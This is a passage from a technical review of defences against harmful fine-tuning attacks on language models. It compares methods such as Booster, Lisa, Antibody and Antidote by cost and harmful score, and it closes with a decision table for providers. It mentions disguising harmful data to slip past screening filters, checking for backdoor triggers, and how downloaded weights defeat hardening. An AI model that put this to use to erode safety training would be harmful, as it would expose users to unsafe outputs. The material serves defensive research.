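Each run needs a harmful score, task accuracy and a measure of general ability at several points during training. Zloczower and colleagues cite a useful check from earlier research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the attack's length and see whether it succeeds more often. They also warn against using an early checkpoint from a long run in place of a short run. Their learning rate started at zero and rose over the first 337 steps, so the early checkpoints had received very little training.

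Nguyen and colleagues found that, in the BeaverTails data used for the RepNoise and Booster experiments, the harmful examples for hardening, attack and testing overlapped. A provider should check its own sets for the same overlap. To look for backdoors, it should also rerun the harmful prompts with the addition of any system prompt, name or tag that recurs in the customer's file.

If customers can download the weights or write their own training loop, a fixed grid is not enough, and a search like TamperBench's is a more realistic test.

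## Choosing and combining defences

A provider that has tested its options still has to choose which to use. Hardening a model before release takes extra computing time once, while a defence during user training takes it on every job. Either can lower the model's accuracy on the customer's task.

### The price of hardening

The alignment times below, in hours, come from experiments on Booster (Huang and colleagues), Antibody (Nguyen and colleagues) and Antidote (Huang and colleagues). All three sets of experiments used Llama2-7B, trained on about 5,000 alignment examples for 20 epochs.

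| Alignment method | Booster experiments | Antibody experiments | Antidote experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Booster | 1.86 | 5.09 | not tested |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | not tested | 1.97 |
| Antibody | not tested | 5.81 | not tested |

Vaccine took twice as long as SFT in every case, which fits its two passes per step. The other ratios varied more. Booster took 3.4 times as long as SFT in one set of experiments and 5.1 times in another, while RepNoise took 5.0 and 2.1 times as long, respectively. Booster computes three gradients per step, which readily explains a factor of about three but not five. A provider should time these methods on its own system before relying on reported figures.

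The ratios matter more than the hours, because commercial safety training presumably uses far more than 5,000 examples. Tuning also multiplies the time needed, because each candidate setting for Booster needs its own alignment run, followed by simulated attacks to test it. A single alignment run took 1.86 hours in the Booster experiments, so trying five values of λ with each of five values of α would take about 46 hours of alignment.

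### The price of defending every job

Defences that act during or after user training add these costs to each job:

| Defence | Extra time per job | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 8% | 3 |
| LDIFS | 53% | 31 |
| Antibody | 77% | 2 |
| Antidote | 5% | 0 |

Huang and colleagues' figures for Lisa, taken from the Lisa experiments, compare runs of equal length, but a tenth of Lisa's steps use alignment data. If the customer's file is to get as many steps as under SFT, the whole job takes about 20% longer. Lisa's memory use also varies. In the Antidote experiments it needed about 20 gigabytes more than SFT, probably in part because Huang and colleagues used much larger LoRA matrices there, which make the saved checkpoint larger.

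Nguyen and colleagues call Antibody's extra 12 minutes per job marginal when they report it, but particularly concerning when they list the method's limitations. The second description seems fairer, because the undefended job took only 16 minutes.

Whether hardening or Lisa is cheaper depends on the number of jobs. If hardening adds C hours to alignment, and Lisa adds a fraction r to jobs that each last T hours, their costs are equal after

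$$N=\frac{C}{r\,T}$$

jobs. In the Booster experiments, Booster added 1.32 hours to alignment and a user's job took 0.10 hours. With r = 0.083, the costs are equal after about 160 jobs. For jobs of 47 minutes, the length in the Antidote experiments, the number falls to about 20. Huang and colleagues point out that one aligned model can serve as the base for millions of jobs. At that scale hardening costs almost nothing per customer, while Lisa would add more than 8,000 hours for every million six-minute jobs.

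This comparison leaves out one advantage of Lisa, which is that a provider can switch it on for only some jobs, such as long runs or jobs from customers it doesn't know. Hardening applies to everyone who uses the model, and changing it means aligning the model again.

Customers may care more about accuracy than about a few minutes of training. In the Booster experiments, average accuracy over four tasks was 60.7% with Booster, 60.0% with SFT and 57.2% with Lisa. Much of Lisa's loss was on AlpacaEval, where accuracy means how often a grader prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Lisa lowered that figure by about four points, and Nguyen and colleagues found a loss of nearly the same size. A provider that considered only training time and accuracy would choose Booster. The reason to choose Lisa is how it performs when the file is more harmful or the run is longer.

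### Screening the file first

How often a defence faces a high ratio of harmful data depends partly on what the provider removes before training. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu argue that high ratios should be rare in practice because screening would catch them. If they are right, a defence that works only at low ratios may be good enough.

Simple arithmetic gives their argument some support. Suppose a filter misses a share m of the harmful examples and keeps all the ordinary ones. The harmful ratio of what remains is

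$$p'=\frac{m\,p}{m\,p+(1-p)}$$

The moderation model that Huang and colleagues used in the Lisa experiments had m = 0.077. It would reduce a harmful ratio of 0.1 to less than 0.01, and a ratio of 0.5 to 0.07. About 41% of the original file would have to be harmful for 5% of the filtered file to be harmful. The filter would flag more than a third of such a file, and a provider could refuse to train on it.

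The same experiments also show why screening is not enough. These are harmful scores averaged over five original ratios from 0.1 to 1:

| Training method | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| Lisa | 39.9 | 34.2 |

The filter alone worked about as well as Lisa alone. With both, the score stayed close to the aligned model's at every ratio. However, the model used for filtering also graded the answers, which probably biases the scores in favour of the filtered runs.

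With filtering and SFT, a wholly harmful file did less damage than one with p = 0.8, scoring 37.2 against 43.2. About 390 harmful examples would have passed the filter from the wholly harmful file, and about 310 from the p = 0.8 file. But the p = 0.8 file also kept its 1,000 ordinary examples, which made its training run more than three times as long. The Booster results also showed a similar number of harmful examples doing more damage in a longer run.

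The 7.7% miss rate applies to harmful examples that nobody had tried to hide. People can disguise harmful data to pass screening, and the filter may then miss most of it. Screening therefore makes high ratios of harmful data rare among careless customers, but it gives much weaker assurance about deliberate attackers.

### Hardening the model and then using Lisa

A provider can also use Lisa on a hardened model without changing either method. Huang and colleagues tried this with Vaccine on files of 5,000 SST2 examples and averaged the results over five ratios from 0 to 0.3:

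| Alignment | User training | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| Vaccine | SFT | 46.9 | 94.5 |
| SFT | Lisa | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| Vaccine | Lisa | 32.9 | 94.0 |

Vaccine alone lowered the score by 1.4 points, and Lisa alone lowered it by 8.7. Together they lowered it by 15.4, more than the sum of 10.1. A provider that tested Vaccine only with plain SFT would have concluded that it was hardly worth doubling the alignment time.

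Combining Booster and Lisa gave much lower scores, from a safer starting point. On GSM8K with ratios from 0.05 to 0.2, Huang and colleagues measured an average harmful score of 11.5 for Booster, 10.4 for Lisa and 1.9 for the two together. The combination's score hardly rose with the ratio or the size of the file. With 2,000 examples at p = 0.1, it was 2.0, compared with 38.5 for Booster alone.

Combining Booster and Lisa still causes most of the accuracy loss seen with Lisa alone. On the same tests with different ratios, the model solved 13.8% of the mathematics problems with the combination, compared with 18.1% with Booster alone and 12.0% with Lisa alone. The loss may depend on the base model, since Gemma2-9B solved 61.1% with the combination and 58.4% with Booster alone.

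Neither set of experiments tested Booster with Lisa on files that were more than 20% harmful. Booster's own protection drops quickly above that ratio, so the combination would depend more on Lisa.

### How Antibody works

Antibody also acts at both stages, but Nguyen and colleagues designed its two parts to work together. The alignment stage flattens the harmful loss. The fine-tuning stage then identifies harmful examples using the model's tendency to refuse.

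#### Flattening the harmful loss

With f for the alignment loss and h for the loss on harmful examples, as before, the sharpness at weights w is

$$S(w)=h(w)-\min_{\|v-w\|\le\rho}h(v)$$

Sharpness here is the largest fall in harmful loss that any move of length ρ or less could produce. Nguyen and colleagues look for the weights with the lowest alignment loss among those with the lowest sharpness. Finding the exact minimum of the harmful loss within that distance would take too long, so the code takes one step of length ρ along the harmful gradient. The sharpness then reduces to the bracketed term in Booster's objective.

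The difference from Booster lies in how strongly training penalises sharpness. Booster uses a fixed λ. Antibody chooses a new value at every step, by looking for the update closest to the ordinary alignment gradient that still lowers the sharpness at a required rate. The solution is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left(\nabla f+\lambda_t\nabla S\right),\qquad \lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\ \xi-\frac{\nabla S\cdot\nabla f}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right\}$$

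where ξ sets the required rate and is 5 by default. The fraction measures how much the alignment gradient already helps. If the two gradients are at right angles, the fraction is zero and λ_t is 5, which is also Booster's default. If safety training is already flattening the harmful loss and the fraction is 2, λ_t falls to 3. If safety training is making the loss steeper and the fraction is −1, λ_t rises to 6.

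Replacing Booster's fixed λ with the adaptive one also lowered the harmful score on AGNEWS from 15.9 to 9.0. In the full Antibody method, the same change made less than one point of difference on each of three tasks, because the second stage had already removed most of the harm.

#### Weighting the customer's examples

Because small harmful gradients can still add up over a long run, Antibody also scores each example during user training by comparing its answer with a stock refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

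$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)}$$

Here x_i is the prompt, y_i is the answer in the customer's file, and π is the probability the current model gives to an answer. The score is positive if the model gives the customer's answer a higher probability than the refusal. As in Bayesian Data Scheduler, a softmax turns the scores into weights, here within each batch. If a batch has three examples with scores of 2, 1 and −2, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from the third. The provider needs a list of refusals (Nguyen and colleagues used 100) but no alignment data at this stage.

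The code recomputes the weights at every step. As the model learns the customer's task, it assigns higher probability to the task answers, and their weights grow. Harmful answers keep low weights as long as the model is more likely to refuse than to give them. This makes the method vulnerable, because if the model learns some harmful behaviour and refusals become less likely, the weights of harmful examples rise and the model learns from them faster.

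To prevent this, the alignment stage also includes the refusal term that Nguyen and colleagues tried with Booster. This term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. The aim is for the model to still prefer refusals after some harmful training, so that the weights stay reliable.

Adding the parts one at a time on GSM8K, with p = 0.2, gave these results:

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
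|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flattening during alignment | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattening and weighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Flattening, weighting and the refusal term | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Every part helped, though the order matters when reading the table. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weighting on an ordinary aligned model, so their results don't show whether a provider could skip the expensive alignment stage and keep most of the benefit.

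Antibody also needed less safety data than Booster. With 1,000 alignment examples and 1,000 harmful ones, its average harmful score over three tasks was 6.4, against 39.3 for Booster. With the usual 4,972 of each, the scores were 1.3 and 13.1. The earlier test in which Booster seemed to need only 50 harmful examples kept the full set of alignment data. A provider with little safety data of any kind should probably not rely on Booster alone.

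#### Antibody's weak cases

On AlpacaEval, when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Lisa's harmful score was 11.4, compared with 24.2 for Antibody and 39.5 for SFT (lower is better). Lisa and Antibody had almost the same task accuracy, about 58%. These results come from a single run, but the gap of nearly 13 points between Lisa and Antibody is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AlpacaEval result probably has more to do with the type of data than with the length of training. The AlpacaEval runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, but Antibody stayed below 10 after 100 epochs on GSM8K. AlpacaEval consists of varied, open-ended instructions, which look more like harmful requests than mathematics problems do. The scores may therefore separate harmful examples from harmless ones less clearly, and learning to answer every instruction may itself make refusals less likely. Nguyen and colleagues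 offer no explanation, so this is a guess.

Another difficulty is that the softmax makes the weights in each batch sum to one, so a batch with no ordinary examples still produces a full-sized harmful update. With a batch size of 16, this almost never happens at p = 0.5. It would happen in nearly a fifth of batches at p = 0.9 and in all of them at p = 1, but the published tests stop at p = 0.25.

Nguyen and colleagues did check the weights on harmful data from another source, 100 examples that Qi's group wrote by hand. These examples still scored lower than ordinary ones, before and after training. This is encouraging, since RepNoise and PATCHER did badly on unfamiliar data. For this test, though, Nguyen and colleagues report only the scores used to set the weights, not how harmful the model's answers became.

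They also compared Antibody with the simpler option of Booster followed by Lisa. These are harmful scores at p = 0.2:

| Base model and task | Booster | Lisa | Booster with Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, AGNEWS | 19.2 | 33.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
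| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 22.1 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The low scores for Booster with Lisa confirm what Huang and colleagues found, and they come from a group with no stake in either method. Antibody was usually a little safer, and Llama2-7B solved more mathematics problems with it (15.1% against 12.2%). But combining Booster and Lisa, both older defences, closes most of the gap between the single defences and Antibody. The combination also adds much less time to each job than Antibody does, although it needs more memory and a supply of alignment data. The comparison leaves out AlpacaEval, where Antibody was weakest.

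### Repairing the model after training

A provider that serves the fine-tuned model has a third chance to act, between the end of training and the customer's first prompt. Antidote uses it to remove weights that seem important for harmful answers. Huang and colleagues run a set of harmful examples D through the fine-tuned model and score each weight by

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\,\|X_j\|$$

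where X_j is the input that weight w_j multiplies. A weight scores highly if it is large and its inputs are strong when the model processes harmful text. The code then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. No further training takes place, and the whole procedure took about two and a half minutes.

Antidote prunes the finished model, so it does not need to know the harmful ratio or the training settings, and its score rose less than other defences' as these became more severe. A company can apply it no matter who wrote the training loop, provided that the company controls what it deploys. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the pruning.

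Removing more weights makes the model safer but less accurate. On SST2, removing 1% gave a harmful score of 73.6 and task accuracy of 95.0%. Removing 15% gave 58.9 and 91.1%, and removing 25% gave 57.0 and 80.1%. Beyond about 15%, accuracy drops sharply for very little gain in safety. The setting is worth checking before reusing the method, because Huang and colleagues state a default of 20% but their main results match the figures for 10%.

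Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. On GSM8K, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 77.8 to 65.3 but also cut accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%, even though Huang and colleagues removed only 5% of the weights. In all these tests, the pruned model still gave harmful answers to more than half the prompts. The aligned model probably did too before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these experiments whether pruning would restore a model that was originally safe.

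The method also probably does not find specifically harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights using ordinary task data instead of harmful data, the average harmful score rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. Undefended models scored about 79 at the same ratios in the main test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing influential weights in general, and only about one point from using harmful data to choose them.

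Antidote gained little from other defences. Averaged over three ratios, the harmful score was 63.4 for Antidote alone, 61.0 with Vaccine before it, 61.2 with Lisa before it and 62.7 with both. Using all three was slightly worse than pairing Antidote with either one, so adding another defence does not always add protection. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues call combining defences from different phases an open problem. Their tests suggest that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks aimed at another.

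### Choosing the alignment data

Before using any of these methods, the provider also has to choose what to include in the safety training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) presents evidence that refusals last longer when this data is unlike the customer's data. The paper suggests that a model whose safety training resembles the customer's task learns to refuse only within a narrow range of text, and that learning the task then overwrites this behaviour.

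To test this, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations and added safety examples based on BeaverTails prompts. They compared the model's internal features for each safety example with those for the customer's data, then chose the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 at random. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca with no defence, with SafeInstr or with BEA. BEA teaches the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret phrase is present, and the provider adds the phrase to every prompt after deployment. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

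| Defence during user training | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| SafeInstr | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| BEA | 14.7 | 8.7 | 5.7 |

Choosing dissimilar alignment data helped in every row, by 5 to 10 points. This benefit therefore adds to the benefit of the later defence. The experiments did not include Lisa or LDIFS, so it is unknown whether the same would hold for them.

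The effect is less regular than it appears in the table. When the customer's file held 100 purely harmful examples and there was no later defence, the model with the least similar data did worst, at 69.7% compared with 67.0% for the most similar. The amount of safety data often mattered more than how it was selected. Using all 7,774 safety examples with no defence gave 32.3% on Alpaca, better than any subset of 5,000.

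A provider also has to align the model before it knows what customers will upload. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes keeping several aligned models and fine-tuning the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's data. Each model would need its own alignment run, which multiplies the compute needed for a method like Booster. Keeping the alignment data private is an easier precaution, because an attacker who has the data could design a file to resemble it.

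### A decision table

The choice of defence depends first on who controls the training, then on how harmful the files are likely to be and how long the runs last. A provider can estimate the harmful ratio from its own screening. If a filter flags 4.6% of a file, catches 92.3% of the harmful examples and wrongly flags few harmless ones, about 5% of the file was harmful before filtering. This estimate fails for data prepared to pass the filter.

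The harmful ratio in the table is measured after screening. A short run is up to about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, as in the default Booster test. A long run is 4,000 steps or more. These boundaries come from tests on models with 7 to 9 billion weights and mostly simple tasks, so a provider should adjust them to fit its own results.

| Who controls training | Expected harmful ratio | Length of training | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
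|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Up to 5% | Short | Booster | Little protection on open-ended instructions, where Lisa is safer |
| Provider | Up to 5% | Long | Booster, then Lisa | Some loss of task accuracy |
| Provider | 5% to 20% | Short or long | Booster, then Lisa; or Antibody if accuracy matters more than training time | No test of the combination on open-ended instructions; Antibody weak on them |
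| Provider | Above 20%, or a suspected attack | Any | Refuse the file; otherwise Lisa with a strong penalty, or Bayesian Data Scheduler | Lisa's score still rises; few tests of the scheduler by other groups |
| Customer writes the training loop, provider serves the model | Any | Any | Booster before release, harmful prompts before deployment, and pruning or refusal to deploy if the model fails | Pruning leaves much of the harm in place |
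| Customer downloads the weights | Up to 5%, by accident | Short | Booster, or PATCHER if customers train all the weights | Protection depends on settings the provider cannot fix |
| Customer downloads the weights | High, on purpose | Long | No dependable defence; decide on release as if the safety training were absent | Hardening only delays the damage |
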